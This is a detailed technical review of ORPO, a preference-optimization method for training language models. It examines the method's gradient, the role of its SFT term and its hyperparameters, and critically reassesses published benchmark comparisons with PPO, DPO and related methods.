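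Two errors in the paper can mislead anyone who checks this derivation. Both the March 2024 preprint and the version published that November omit the minus sign in front of δ. Taken literally, that gradient would train the model to prefer rejected responses. The error does not affect training in practice, because the loss formula is correct and training software derives the gradient from it automatically. The second error concerns the factor 1/(1 − P), which grows with P, from 1.11 at a P of 0.1 to 5 at 0.8. Hong and colleagues wrote in the preprint that it amplifies the gradient when P is low, but the published version corrects this.

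Hong and colleagues argue that this growth makes the model adapt faster to the chosen responses as they become more likely. They leave out that δ shrinks at the same time. The following table holds the rejected response's P at 0.301 and varies the chosen response's P. The last two columns give δ/(1 − P) for each response, which is the strength of the push on its log-probability before multiplying by λ.

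| P of chosen response | δ | 1/(1 − P), chosen | Push up on chosen | Push down on rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.368 | 0.425 | 1.58 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| 0.80 | 0.097 | 5 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| 0.95 | 0.022 | 20 | 0.44 | 0.03 |

Once the chosen response is likely, the two factors nearly cancel for it, and the push on it weakens slightly. It would strengthen only if the rejected response had a P above 0.5. The push on the rejected response almost disappears, so the preference term does little except reinforce the chosen one.

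The SFT term adds a constant upward push of 1 on the chosen response. In the first row, with λ at 0.1, the total push is 1.07 upward on the chosen response and 0.06 downward on the rejected one, a ratio of about 17.5 to 1, so ORPO at this setting is mostly SFT with a small correction. With λ at 1.0, the pushes are 1.67 and 0.61, and the ratio drops to 2.7 to 1.

### Why odds instead of probabilities

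A simpler preference term would use the ratio of the two probabilities, P(y_w | x)/P(y_l | x), without converting them to odds. Hong and colleagues argue that this would suppress rejected responses too strongly when training combines it with SFT. The log ratio has to be large to make −log sigmoid small, and a plain probability ratio needs a more extreme contrast between the two responses to reach the same value. Suppose the chosen response has a P of 0.5 and the log ratio has to reach 2. The rejected response must then fall to a P of 0.12 with odds, but to 0.07 with plain probabilities. If the plain log ratio is also multiplied by 0.2, as DPO multiplies its own log ratios by β, the rejected response must fall to about 0.00002 for the scaled value to reach 2.

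To illustrate the difference, they drew 50,000 pairs of random numbers between 0 and 1. The log probability ratios clustered around zero, and the log odds ratios spread much wider (the standard deviations work out at about 1.4 and 2.6). But these random numbers are often much higher than the probabilities in training. On Mistral 7B, the average log-probabilities ran roughly between −1 and −2.5, so P was between about 0.37 and 0.08. In this range the odds are not much larger than the probability. For example, average log-probabilities of −2.0 and −2.3 give a log probability ratio of 0.30 and a log odds ratio of 0.34.

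The gradient gives a better reason to use odds. With a plain ratio of probabilities, the factors 1/(1 − P) drop out, so the upward push on the chosen response always equals the downward push on the rejected one. For the three rows of the table above, both pushes would be 0.45, 0.27 and 0.24. The odds ratio pushes the rejected response down somewhat harder at the start (0.61) but far more gently at the end (0.03). This advantage appears only once the chosen responses are quite likely.

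Hong and colleagues also trained a model with each ratio, using the same settings, on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 61,000 preference pairs. With the probability ratio, the average log-probability of rejected responses quickly fell below −4 (P below 0.02). With the odds ratio, it fell that far only after the model had begun to overfit. This supports their choice of the odds ratio, though the gap is larger than the formulas would suggest at such low probabilities. They did not compare the quality of the two models' answers.

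Gaikwad (2025), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, gives a reason to think that the odds matter less. His algorithm reduces preference losses to a standard form and puts ORPO in the same class as SimPO (simple preference optimization), which also has no reference model but compares average log-probabilities directly. The two are equivalent in that they rank responses in the same order, because higher probability always means higher odds. They can still train a model differently. A pair with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 has the same odds ratio, 2.25, as a pair with 0.2 and 0.1, so ORPO treats the two pairs as equally well separated. SimPO's loss depends instead on the probability ratios, which are 1.125 and 2. Gaikwad's comparison also leaves out ORPO's SFT term, which SimPO lacks.

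### The weight of the preference term

Hong and colleagues used a λ of 0.1 for Mistral 7B, 0.2 for Llama-2 7B and 0.25 for the smaller Phi-2. To see what λ does, they trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback with three values of it and tracked the probabilities of both responses.

| λ | Chosen responses | Rejected responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | more likely | no decrease, close to the chosen ones |
| 0.5 | more likely | less likely |
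| 1.0 | less likely | less likely, with a wider gap |

At λ = 0.1, the rejected responses keep their probability, although ORPO's motivation might lead one to expect it to fall. The gap opens because the probability of the chosen responses rises faster. The two move in opposite directions only at λ = 0.5.

The fall of the chosen responses at 1.0 looks odd, since both terms of the loss push them up. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, explain how it can happen. An update changes parameters that both responses share. If a is the push up on the chosen response, b the push down on the rejected one, and g_w and g_l the gradients of their log-probabilities, then

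change in the chosen log-probability ≈ step size × ( a |g_w|² − b g_w · g_l )

The product g_w · g_l measures how much the two gradients point the same way. When it is large, lowering the probability of the rejected response also lowers that of the chosen one. Yuan and colleagues demonstrated this with DPO on GPT-2, using pairs that differed in one word. The correct answer became more likely when the answers were just "Positive" and "Negative", but less likely when both continued with "sentiment based on my judgement". Its probability fell further than with a shorter shared ending.

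In DPO, a and b are equal. An SFT term increases a without changing b, so the probability of the chosen response is more likely to rise. Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on summaries of Reddit posts with several methods of this kind and found that the probability of the chosen responses rose consistently, while DPO lowered the probability of both chosen and rejected responses. They did not test ORPO, but its pushes fit into the same formula. With the numbers from the worked example, the probability of the chosen response falls only if g_w · g_l is more than 17.5 times |g_w|² at a λ of 0.1, or more than 2.7 times at a λ of 1.0. Even at 1.0, the rejected gradient must be much larger than the chosen one. Yuan and colleagues often found larger rejected gradients with DPO. The formula also covers only a single pair, and in real training the updates for other pairs interfere.

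Ren and Sutherland describe another way the chosen response can lose probability, which they call the squeezing effect. Language models compute next-token probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates a score for each token and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose four possible next tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and an update pushes down the last one. One large gradient step (of size 1 on the scores) changes the probabilities to 0.80, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.002. The last token loses less than 0.01, but the middle two lose about 0.1 between them, and all of it goes to the token that was already most likely. If the chosen response continues with the second token, that response becomes less likely. The effect is worst when the rejected token was improbable before the update.

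*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) proposes limiting this effect in DPO by weakening the push on rejected responses once they are very unlikely. ORPO's δ already weakens this push to some extent, provided the chosen response stays likely. If both responses become less likely together, as they did at a λ of 1.0, δ weakens the push less.

The weight λ also affected which tasks the model did well on. On MT-Bench, the Mistral model trained with a λ of 1.0 did worse than the one trained with 0.1 in maths, reasoning and information extraction, but better in roleplay, the humanities and STEM, where questions tend to have no single correct answer. Hong and colleagues infer that a high λ makes the model adapt too closely to the chosen responses. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that those responses became less likely. Another possible explanation is that correct tokens lost probability, which would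 hurt maths more than roleplay because maths answers have fewer acceptable wordings. MT-Bench has only ten questions per category, so the evidence for either explanation is weak.

A high λ may still suit some data. *ORPO-Distill* (2025), which uses ORPO to train a small model on reasoning written by other models, sets λ to 1 to steer the small model away from wrong solutions. Its rejected responses are incorrect reasoning, whereas a rejected response in a general preference dataset may be correct but less helpful. The effect of a high λ also depends on the model. When Hong and colleagues trained OPT-350M on HH-RLHF with a λ of 1.0, the rejected responses became less likely, but by their account the chosen ones stayed about as likely as under SFT alone.

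### What takes the place of the KL penalty

ORPO has no KL penalty or reference model to keep the policy near its starting point. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, says that the SFT term "serves the same role as KL-to-reference in other methods". This is partly right, since a preference term needs a constraint.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) show why with a small example in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*. The three possible responses are a (good), b (mediocre) and c (bad), and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. The dataset contains a single comparison, in which a beat b. DPO's loss reaches its minimum as soon as b has a probability of zero, however the rest is divided between a and c. A policy that writes c half the time can therefore minimize the loss, even though DPO has a reference model. ORPO's preference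 term has the same defect, since the odds ratio becomes infinite when the odds of b reach zero. Adding the SFT loss for a removes the defect, because that loss is 0.69 when the probability of a is 0.5 and reaches zero only when it is 1.

Liu and colleagues also prove that adding an SFT loss to DPO limits overoptimization, the harm done by optimizing an imperfect training signal too strongly. In their analysis, the weight of DPO's KL penalty changes only the size of the update for each pair, whereas an SFT loss also changes its direction. The guarantee depends on how well the dataset covers the responses of a good policy. They mention that ORPO has a similar component, but their proof is for a loss that keeps the reference model, so it does not directly apply to ORPO.

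ORPO's SFT term pulls the policy towards the chosen responses, whereas a KL penalty keeps it close to the reference model. The KL penalty starts at zero and grows as the policy moves away from the reference model. The SFT loss usually starts high, because the model has not yet learned the chosen responses, and falls as the policy moves towards them. Minimizing the SFT loss is equivalent to minimizing a KL divergence between the chosen responses in the dataset and the policy, and the starting model does not appear in that divergence.

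SFT can move a model far from its starting point. *SRFT* (2025) compared the token probabilities of Qwen-2.5-Math-7B before and after fine-tuning. SFT changed them substantially across the whole response, while reinforcement learning left most of them nearly unchanged. The experiment covered one model and did not include ORPO, but when λ is 0.1, most of ORPO's training signal comes from the same SFT loss.

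The best policy under RLHF spreads its probability over many responses. Under ORPO, if each prompt in the dataset has one chosen response, both terms of the loss reach their minimum when the policy always writes that response word for word. SFT alone has the same minimum, but ORPO's preference term changes how the policy develops during training. This affects the final model because training stops long before the model has memorized its data.

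This makes ORPO depend heavily on how good the chosen responses are in absolute terms. If both answers in a pair are wrong, RLHF may still lead the policy to a third that scores higher than either, whereas ORPO trains the policy to reproduce the better of the two. The SFT term also helps preserve only the skills that the dataset covers. If the starting model writes good code but the dataset contains none, the loss does not penalize a decline in that skill. RLHF has a similar gap because it computes the KL penalty only on its own training prompts, but on those prompts the penalty covers whatever the policy writes. Liu and colleagues note that the SFT loss in their method could use the initial model's own responses instead of the chosen ones, which would again tie the policy to its starting point.

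## The 2024 experiments that set ORPO against PPO and DPO

Hong and colleagues compared ORPO with both PPO and DPO on the same data, which few researchers have done since. They used Meta's open OPT language models at 125 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters, all small even for 2024. At each size, and on both HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, they trained one model with SFT alone, one with SFT and then DPO, one with SFT and then PPO, and one with ORPO directly from the pretrained model.

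For each dataset the team trained two reward models, one from OPT-350M and one from OPT-1.3B. The smaller one supplied the reward for PPO. The team used the larger one instead of human judges to score two models' answers to the same test prompts, and the answer with the higher score won. Because the models sampled their answers at random, the team ran three rounds and averaged the results. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that ORPO won.

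| Dataset | Model size | Against SFT | Against DPO | Against PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 125M | 84.0 | 41.7 | 66.1 |
| HH-RLHF | 350M | 82.7 | 49.4 | 79.4 |
| HH-RLHF | 1.3B | 78.0 | 70.9 | 65.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 125M | 73.2 | 48.8 | 71.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 350M | 80.5 | 50.5 | 85.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 1.3B | 69.4 | 57.8 | 65.7 |

ORPO beat PPO at every size on both datasets. It lost to DPO at 125M on HH-RLHF, beat it at 1.3B on both datasets, and was close to even with it in the other three comparisons. The reported standard deviations are all around 1 point or lower, but they seem to measure only the variation across the three rounds of sampling. Retraining the models could change the results by more than that. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO five times, changing only the random seed, and its accuracy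 on school maths problems had a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

### How little PPO improved the SFT model

The paper does not list win rates for PPO and DPO against SFT, but one can estimate them from the table. If the Bradley–Terry formula holds for whole models, each model has a single score, and the log odds of one model beating another equal the difference between their scores. At 1.3B on HH-RLHF, ORPO's log odds are 1.27 against SFT and 0.66 against PPO. The difference of 0.61 corresponds to a win rate of 65% for PPO over SFT. The same calculation gives the other estimates below, in percent.

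| Dataset | Model size | ORPO over SFT (measured) | DPO over SFT (estimated) | PPO over SFT (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 125M | 84.0 | 88 | 73 |
| HH-RLHF | 350M | 82.7 | 83 | 55 |
| HH-RLHF | 1.3B | 78.0 | 59 | 65 |
| UltraFeedback | 125M | 73.2 | 74 | 52 |
| UltraFeedback | 350M | 80.5 | 80 | 41 |
| UltraFeedback | 1.3B | 69.4 | 62 | 54 |

These figures are rough, but PPO on UltraFeedback apparently had almost no effect on two of the models and made the third worse. In the InstructGPT tests, by contrast, people preferred the PPO-trained model to the SFT model 73.4% of the time. So ORPO beat PPO by large margins in good part because the PPO runs achieved little.

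Hong and colleagues plotted the judge's scores for each method and found that the PPO models had oddly shaped distributions with low averages. They attribute this to the known instability of PPO and to a "reward mismatch", meaning that PPO raised the score from the 350M reward model while the 1.3B judge rated the answers differently.

The mismatch is plausible, but the published scores cannot confirm it because they all come from the judge. Low scores from the 350M reward model would mean that PPO had failed to optimize its reward, while high scores would mean that the PPO models had learned to exploit the reward model's errors. The experiment made such exploitation more likely by using a reward model about a quarter of the size of the largest policy, whereas InstructGPT's reward model was more than four times the size of its smallest policy. Training PPO on the 1.3B reward model would have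 meant optimizing the judge's own score, but the team could have solved this problem by using a still larger judge.

Researchers usually deal with PPO's instability by trying many settings, but the paper lists only one PPO configuration, apart from answer-length limits that differ between the datasets. Two of its values could have hurt PPO's results. The KL penalty started with a coefficient of 0.1, five times InstructGPT's, which may have kept the policy close to the SFT model, although the two coefficients are not strictly comparable because the reward scales differ. The discount factor was 0.99, which shrinks a reward by 1% for every token between it and the token being credited. The first token of a 300-token answer is therefore credited with only about 5% of the final score.

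The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how well PPO can perform when it is well tuned. *Controlled Diversity* (2025) notes that later research often found that PPO outperformed both DPO and ORPO.

A separate problem is that the judge was trained on the same preference pairs as the models it judged, so it shares any flaw in those pairs. If the labels favour long answers, for example, a model that learned to write long answers wins. Such a shared flaw could help any of the methods, and the paper does not report answer lengths for the OPT models. It may help ORPO a little more, because ORPO trains the policy throughout to reproduce the chosen responses, which the judge learned to score highly.

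### Unequal training and the trend against DPO

The methods also differed in training length and learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. The table gives the peak learning rate in millionths.

| | SFT | DPO | PPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | pretrained model | SFT model | SFT model | pretrained model |
| Peak learning rate | 10 | 5 | 10 | 8 |
| Passes through the data | 1 | up to 3 | not listed | up to 10 |

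ORPO's loss includes the SFT loss, so ORPO may have had up to ten times as much supervised training as the SFT baseline. We therefore cannot tell from its wins over SFT how much the odds-ratio term contributed. SFT with the same number of passes would have been a fairer baseline, especially as InstructGPT's human ratings kept improving over 16 passes. However, Hong and colleagues kept the ORPO checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out data, which may have come from an early pass. They chose DPO checkpoints in the same way and usually kept the first or second of three, but they do not report which ORPO checkpoint they kept.

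The result that looks most promising for ORPO is its rising win rate against DPO, from 41.7% to 70.9% on HH-RLHF and from 48.8% to 57.8% on UltraFeedback. The estimates above suggest that this trend mostly reflects DPO's poor performance at 1.3B. Between 350M and 1.3B, ORPO's lead over SFT shrank on both datasets, but DPO's shrank much more, from about 83% to 59% on HH-RLHF and from 80% to 62% on UltraFeedback.

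The learning rate is one possible cause, because the team used the same one for DPO at every size and larger models usually need smaller updates. In *Camels in a Changing Climate*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained Llama-2 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters with DPO at a tenth of this rate, which they call "required for stable and effective DPO training". Nobody has published a run of the OPT experiment at a lower rate, so this explanation remains a guess. Three sizes up to 1.3B are also a weak basis for predicting results at larger ones. Li compared SFT with four preference methods, including DPO, and found that their ranking reversed between 3 and 7 billion parameters.

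ORPO is sensitive to the learning rate too, although Hong and colleagues write that it "does not require any special hyperparameter". *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs* (2025) tested their learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁶ on a model that solved 76.1% of the GSM8K maths problems before training. The model solved 45.6% after training at that rate and 76.9% after training at 7 × 10⁻⁷.

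### Phi-2 and Llama-2 against their own baselines

Hong and colleagues also used ORPO to train three larger models on UltraFeedback: Microsoft's Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters), Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B. They tested these on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses GPT-4 Turbo as the baseline, and AlpacaEval 1.0, which uses text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model that is far easier to beat. Zephyr is Hugging Face's chat model, trained from Mistral 7B with DPO, and Llama-2 Chat is Meta's, trained with RLHF. The scores are win rates in percent, not corrected for length.

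| Model | Size | Method | AlpacaEval 1.0 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 2.7B | SFT | 48.37 | 0.11 |
| Phi-2 | 2.7B | SFT + DPO | 50.63 | 0.78 |
| Phi-2 | 2.7B | ORPO | 71.80 | 6.35 |
| Llama-2 Chat | 7B | RLHF | 71.34 | 4.96 |
| Llama-2 Chat | 13B | RLHF | 81.09 | 7.70 |
| Llama-2 | 7B | ORPO | 81.26 | 9.44 |
| Zephyr-α | 7B | SFT + DPO | 85.76 | 8.35 |
| Zephyr-β | 7B | SFT + DPO | 90.60 | 10.99 |
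| Mistral-ORPO-α | 7B | ORPO | 87.92 | 11.33 |
| Mistral-ORPO-β | 7B | ORPO | 91.41 | 12.20 |

Only the Phi-2 rows compare methods that the same team ran on the same model. ORPO wins there by 21 points on AlpacaEval 1.0, but the baselines are suspiciously weak. One scores 0.11% on AlpacaEval 2.0, or about one win in 805 prompts. *phi-2-dpo*, by the independent developer lxuechen, reports 81.37% on AlpacaEval for a Phi-2 model trained with DPO on only 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs, well above the ORPO model. That run used a learning rate six times higher than the ORPO paper's, so too high a rate is unlikely to explain the weak DPO baseline on Phi-2. It also started from a different SFT model, which may have mattered most.

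The Llama-2 7B baselines produced outputs that "could not be evaluated", both after one pass of SFT and after three further passes of DPO. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence that ORPO learns quickly from limited data. But Llama-2 7B can learn to chat from SFT alone. Ivison and colleagues reached 72.3% on AlpacaEval 1.0 by fine-tuning it on about 114,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, and 85.1% with a broader mix of SFT data followed by DPO on UltraFeedback. They had more SFT data, but if a model produces unusable text after a pass through some 61,000 good answers, the cause is more likely a fault in the setup than a limit of SFT. Hong and colleagues' paper has no working DPO baseline of its own at 7 billion parameters, and no PPO baseline above 1.3 billion.

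### Llama-2 Chat and Zephyr

The released chat models only partly fill that gap. ORPO on Llama-2 7B beat Llama-2 Chat 7B by about 10 points on AlpacaEval 1.0 and narrowly matched the 13B version. But Meta trained Llama-2 Chat on different data, including a large amount of human feedback, and with safety as one of its aims. On ToxiGen, a test of how often a model writes toxic text, Ivison and colleagues measured 0% for Llama-2 Chat and 64% for Zephyr-β. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) state in *Zephyr* that they did not consider safety. AlpacaEval's maintainers warn that it does not evaluate safety and consists mainly of simple instructions.

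The scores also depend on how they were measured. AlpacaEval 1.0 did not fix which version of GPT-4 judged the answers, so Ivison and colleagues chose one version and tested the models again. Llama-2 Chat 7B rose from 71.34% to 87.3%, and Zephyr-β fell from 90.60% to 86.3%, reversing their order. Other details of the setup may have contributed, but the 16-point change for Llama-2 Chat is larger than ORPO's lead over that model.

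Zephyr is a closer comparison because it has the same base model and preference data as Mistral-ORPO. Tunstall and colleagues first fine-tuned Mistral 7B on about 200,000 dialogues written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, then ran three passes of DPO on UltraFeedback. Mistral-ORPO-α was trained only on UltraFeedback, in a single pass according to the paper's opening figure. It scored slightly higher than Zephyr-β on AlpacaEval 2.0 and lower on 1.0. Mistral-ORPO-β, trained on a cleaned version of the data, scored higher than Zephyr-β on both, by 1.2 points on 2.0 and 0.8 on 1.0. Each score has a standard error of about 1 point, so the two methods are effectively tied. Cleaning the data raised ORPO's score on version 1.0 by 3.5 points, more than the difference between ORPO and DPO.

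Correcting for answer length could change this comparison in either direction. Ivison and colleagues found that Zephyr-β's answers were nearly twice as long as those of their own 7B DPO model, so the correction might well favour ORPO.

The two models also nearly tied on the other benchmarks. On MT-Bench, Mistral-ORPO-β scored 7.32 out of 10 and Zephyr-β scored 7.33. ORPO did just as well on the follow-up questions (7.00 against 6.98), although its training data contained only single exchanges. On four multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning, ORPO was ahead on two and behind on two, never by more than 2 points.

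ORPO has a clear lead on IFEval, which uses code rather than an AI judge to check whether answers obey instructions such as a word limit. *Reference-free Monolitic Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO)*, written by the paper's first author as jiwooya1000, reports that Mistral-ORPO-β followed every instruction in 52.9% of prompts, against 42.3% for Zephyr-β. However, the Zephyr score comes from someone else's social media post, and a different prompt format could account for part of the gap.

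ORPO roughly matched a good DPO model with 61,000 training conversations instead of about 270,000, and without a separate SFT stage. DPO needed that stage. When Tunstall and colleagues ran DPO directly on the pretrained Mistral 7B, it learned nothing useful from the preferences. Roughly matching a good DPO model under these conditions is better evidence for ORPO than its wins over failed baselines. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) later ran a retest and also found ORPO ahead on pretrained models.

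### Diversity and training time

To measure how varied the answers were, Hong and colleagues sampled five answers to each of 160 AlpacaEval prompts. Google's Gemini-Pro converted each answer into a vector that represents its content, and the team averaged the cosine similarity between vectors. A similarity of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, so higher values mean less variety. (The formula in the paper could never exceed 0.25, so the reported values must be ordinary averages.)

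| Model | Answers to the same prompt | Answers to different prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, SFT + DPO | 0.801 | 0.602 |
| Phi-2, ORPO | 0.891 | 0.517 |
| Llama-2, SFT + DPO | 0.889 | 0.566 |
| Llama-2, ORPO | 0.901 | 0.509 |

ORPO's answers to the same prompt were more alike than DPO's, while its answers to different prompts were more varied. The first result fits the loss, whose SFT term pulls the policy towards a single chosen response for each prompt. Hong and colleagues take the second as a sign that ORPO's answers are more specific to the instruction. They may be right, but both DPO models here are the doubtful baselines from the AlpacaEval tests, and the Llama-2 one is the model whose outputs they could not evaluate. A broken model that writes similar text whatever the prompt would also score high in the last column. Hong and colleagues did not measure the diversity of any RLHF model.

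ORPO's reduction in computation is easier to verify. DPO needs four passes through a network for each pair because it uses a reference model, while ORPO needs two. On Mistral 7B with two A100 GPUs, one pass through the UltraFeedback dataset took 12.6 hours with DPO and 5.5 hours with ORPO. ORPO also left enough memory to process four examples at a time on each GPU instead of one. The DPO figure excludes SFT, so ORPO's full advantage is larger when both methods make one pass through the data. The advantage disappears at the maximum settings listed for the smaller models, which are ten passes through the data for ORPO and three for DPO. At the speeds measured on Mistral 7B, ORPO would take 55 hours and DPO would take 38 hours plus the time for SFT. The paper gives no training time for PPO.

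## ORPO retested with a separate fine-tuning stage

ORPO omits both the reference model and the separate SFT stage used in DPO. Hong and colleagues compared only the complete methods, so their results cannot show the effect of each omission. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) restored the SFT stage but not the reference model. They trained ORPO, DPO and six related methods on the same data and searched for the best settings for each, which took about 651 GPU-days.

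### One stage against two

The first experiment used UltraFeedback and Meta's pretrained model Llama 3.1 8B. The SFT stage used only the chosen responses from the UltraFeedback pairs, so the two-stage models were not trained on any text that one-stage ORPO lacked. One-stage ORPO could make two passes through the data, while the two-stage models made one pass of SFT and one of preference training, so the total amount of training was similar.

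After SFT, the team tried both the full ORPO loss and its preference term (L_OR) without the SFT term. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 and win rates on ArenaHard, in percent.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.7 | 3.5 |
| One-stage ORPO | 14.8 | 8.4 |
| SFT, then the complete ORPO loss | 13.4 | 7.7 |
| SFT, then ORPO's preference term | 24.1 | 15.3 |
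| SFT, then DPO | 23.4 | 17.5 |

Doing SFT in a separate first stage and then dropping the SFT term from ORPO's loss raised its AlpacaEval score by 9.3 points, to about the level of DPO. The two methods' ArenaHard scores have overlapping confidence intervals. Adding the SFT stage but keeping the SFT term in the loss gave a slightly lower score than one-stage ORPO.

The learning rate may explain part of this. Two-stage training can use a high rate to teach the model to answer instructions and a much lower one for the preferences, while one-stage ORPO needs one rate for both. Here the SFT rate was 6 × 10⁻⁶, and the preference rate was at most 1 × 10⁻⁶. But the complete ORPO loss also scored poorly when it was applied after SFT at these lower preference rates, so the learning rate cannot be the whole explanation.

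The team searched more settings for one-stage ORPO, trying three learning rates, four values of λ and one or two passes. The best results came with a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ and a λ of 1.0, both the highest values tried, so raising either further might have narrowed the gap. The better results at high λ agree with the two-stage result, since raising λ reduces the relative weight of the SFT term. Hong and colleagues had used a λ of 0.1 for Mistral 7B.

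### The SFT loss inside the preference term

Gorbatovski and colleagues had a mathematical reason to suspect that ORPO could do without its SFT term. Write P_w and P_l for the per-token probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. The odds ratio is then

OR = P_w(1 − P_l) / ( P_l(1 − P_w) )

The sigmoid of log OR equals OR/(1 + OR), which gives

sigmoid(log OR) = P_w(1 − P_l) / ( P_w(1 − P_l) + P_l(1 − P_w) )

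Taking the negative logarithm splits the preference term into three parts:

L_OR = −log P_w − log(1 − P_l) + log( P_w(1 − P_l) + P_l(1 − P_w) )

The first part is the SFT loss on the chosen response. The second part grows as the rejected response becomes more likely. The third is never positive, because it is the logarithm of the probability that exactly one of two independent events happens, which cannot exceed 1. With the earlier example of P_w = 0.368 and P_l = 0.301, the parts are 1.000, 0.358 and −0.804, which add up to the same 0.554.

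The full ORPO loss therefore includes −log P_w twice, once with a weight of 1 and once with a weight of λ. Gorbatovski and colleagues call the separate SFT term "potentially redundant" for this reason. The identity supports this claim less than it seems to, because the third part also depends on P_w. In the example, the first part pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up with a strength of 1 and the third part pushes it down with a strength of 0.33, which leaves the net push of 0.67 that the gradient formula gave.

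The same algebra works for other losses. For any two numbers a and b, −log sigmoid(a − b) equals −a + log(e^a + e^b). DPO's loss has this form, so it also contains a multiple of the SFT loss, yet DPO failed when Tunstall and colleagues ran it on a pretrained model without SFT. The ORPO experiment is much better evidence for removing the SFT term than the algebra is.

### A temperature for the log odds

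ORPO has no equivalent of DPO's β, so Gorbatovski and colleagues added one to the preference term:

L_OR = −log sigmoid( β log OR )

A β of 1 gives the original term. Changing β differs from changing λ because β also controls how quickly the term's effect fades once the policy separates a pair. At β = 1, the factor δ for a pair with an odds ratio of 20 is about a tenth of its value for a pair whose responses are equally likely. At β = 0.5, it is more than a third. With a lower β, the policy thus keeps training on pairs it already ranks correctly.

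Tuning β added 3.46 points to two-stage ORPO's AlpacaEval score on Llama 3.1 8B. It added 7.0 points on summaries of Reddit posts, which Llama 3.2 3B wrote and GPT-4o judged. The best values for chat were 0.5 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.2 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.7 for Mistral 7B. The best values for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models on maths problems were much lower, at 0.001 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.005 for the 14-billion one. At such low values the sigmoid stays close to 0.5 for any realistic pair, so δ hardly shrinks.

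### Eight methods with tuned settings

For the main comparison, the team first trained each Llama model on UltraChat, the source of Zephyr's dialogues, and then applied each method to UltraFeedback. Besides DPO and ORPO, they tested SimPO, ASFT (aligned supervised fine-tuning, originally a one-stage method like ORPO) and four variants of DPO that keep the reference model: IPO, APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO. They ran ORPO and ASFT in their two-stage form with β. "Pairwise" losses depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores, while "pointwise" losses also depend on each score itself.

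| Method | Reference model | Loss | AlpacaEval, 3B | ArenaHard, 3B | AlpacaEval, 8B | ArenaHard, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | – | 5.02 | 1.4 | 10.27 | 2.6 |
| DPO | yes | pairwise | 11.43 | 6.8 | 26.82 | 19.0 |
| IPO | yes | pairwise | 11.24 | 6.8 | 28.18 | 19.1 |
| SimPO | no | pairwise | 10.56 | 6.4 | 27.65 | 21.5 |
| ORPO | no | pairwise | 10.67 | 6.6 | 28.25 | 20.9 |
| APO-Zero | yes | pointwise | 10.36 | 6.0 | 23.15 | 17.3 |
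| NCA | yes | pointwise | 10.33 | 5.1 | 23.21 | 15.1 |
| Cal-DPO | yes | pointwise | 10.62 | 4.8 | 23.19 | 15.2 |
| ASFT | no | pointwise | 10.63 | 5.1 | 20.82 | 13.5 |

ORPO has the highest AlpacaEval score at 8 billion parameters, but its lead of 1.4 points over DPO is within the statistical error. The lead is also partly due to a larger search. Each AlpacaEval score in the table is the best that any setting achieved on that same benchmark, and for the 8B model the team tested 24 combinations of β and learning rate for ORPO, 18 for DPO and 7 for SimPO. The second- and third-best runs average 24.4 for ORPO, 25.8 for DPO and 26.7 for SimPO. Someone with time for just a few runs might well get a better model from DPO.

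Software can check the final answers to maths problems, so these results do not depend on an AI judge. Averaged over six benchmarks, ORPO solved 29.7% of problems with the 7B Qwen model and DPO solved 30.2%. With the 14B model, both solved 32.8%. SFT alone solved 22.2% with the 7B model and 24.0% with the 14B, so both methods improved on it considerably. SimPO solved slightly fewer problems than ORPO and DPO, at 28.9% and 31.5%.

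### Why pairwise losses did better

At 8 billion parameters, the pairwise methods scored an average of 5.1 points higher on AlpacaEval than the pointwise ones. Every pairwise method scored higher than every pointwise one. With four methods in each group, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 70. At 3 billion parameters, the average difference was only 0.5 points.

The cleanest comparison is between ORPO and ASFT, since both use log odds and neither has a reference model. With s_w and s_l for the log odds of the chosen and rejected responses, their preference terms at β = 1 are

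ORPO: −log sigmoid( s_w − s_l )

ASFT: −log sigmoid( s_w ) − log sigmoid( −s_l )

ASFT's term equals the first two parts of the identity above, −log P_w − log(1 − P_l). Suppose the log odds are 3 for the chosen response and 1 for the rejected one. ORPO's term is then 0.13 and ASFT's is 1.36. If both log odds drop by 2, to 1 and −1, the gap between them stays the same, so ORPO's term doesn't change, but ASFT's falls to 0.63. ASFT therefore rewards the policy for lowering both scores in this case.

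Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that this wastes part of the model's capacity. On some prompts all the answers score high, perhaps because the wording of any reasonable answer is predictable, and on others they all score low. Unlike a pairwise loss, a pointwise loss directly pushes the policy to even out these differences between prompts, even though they have no bearing on which answer is better.

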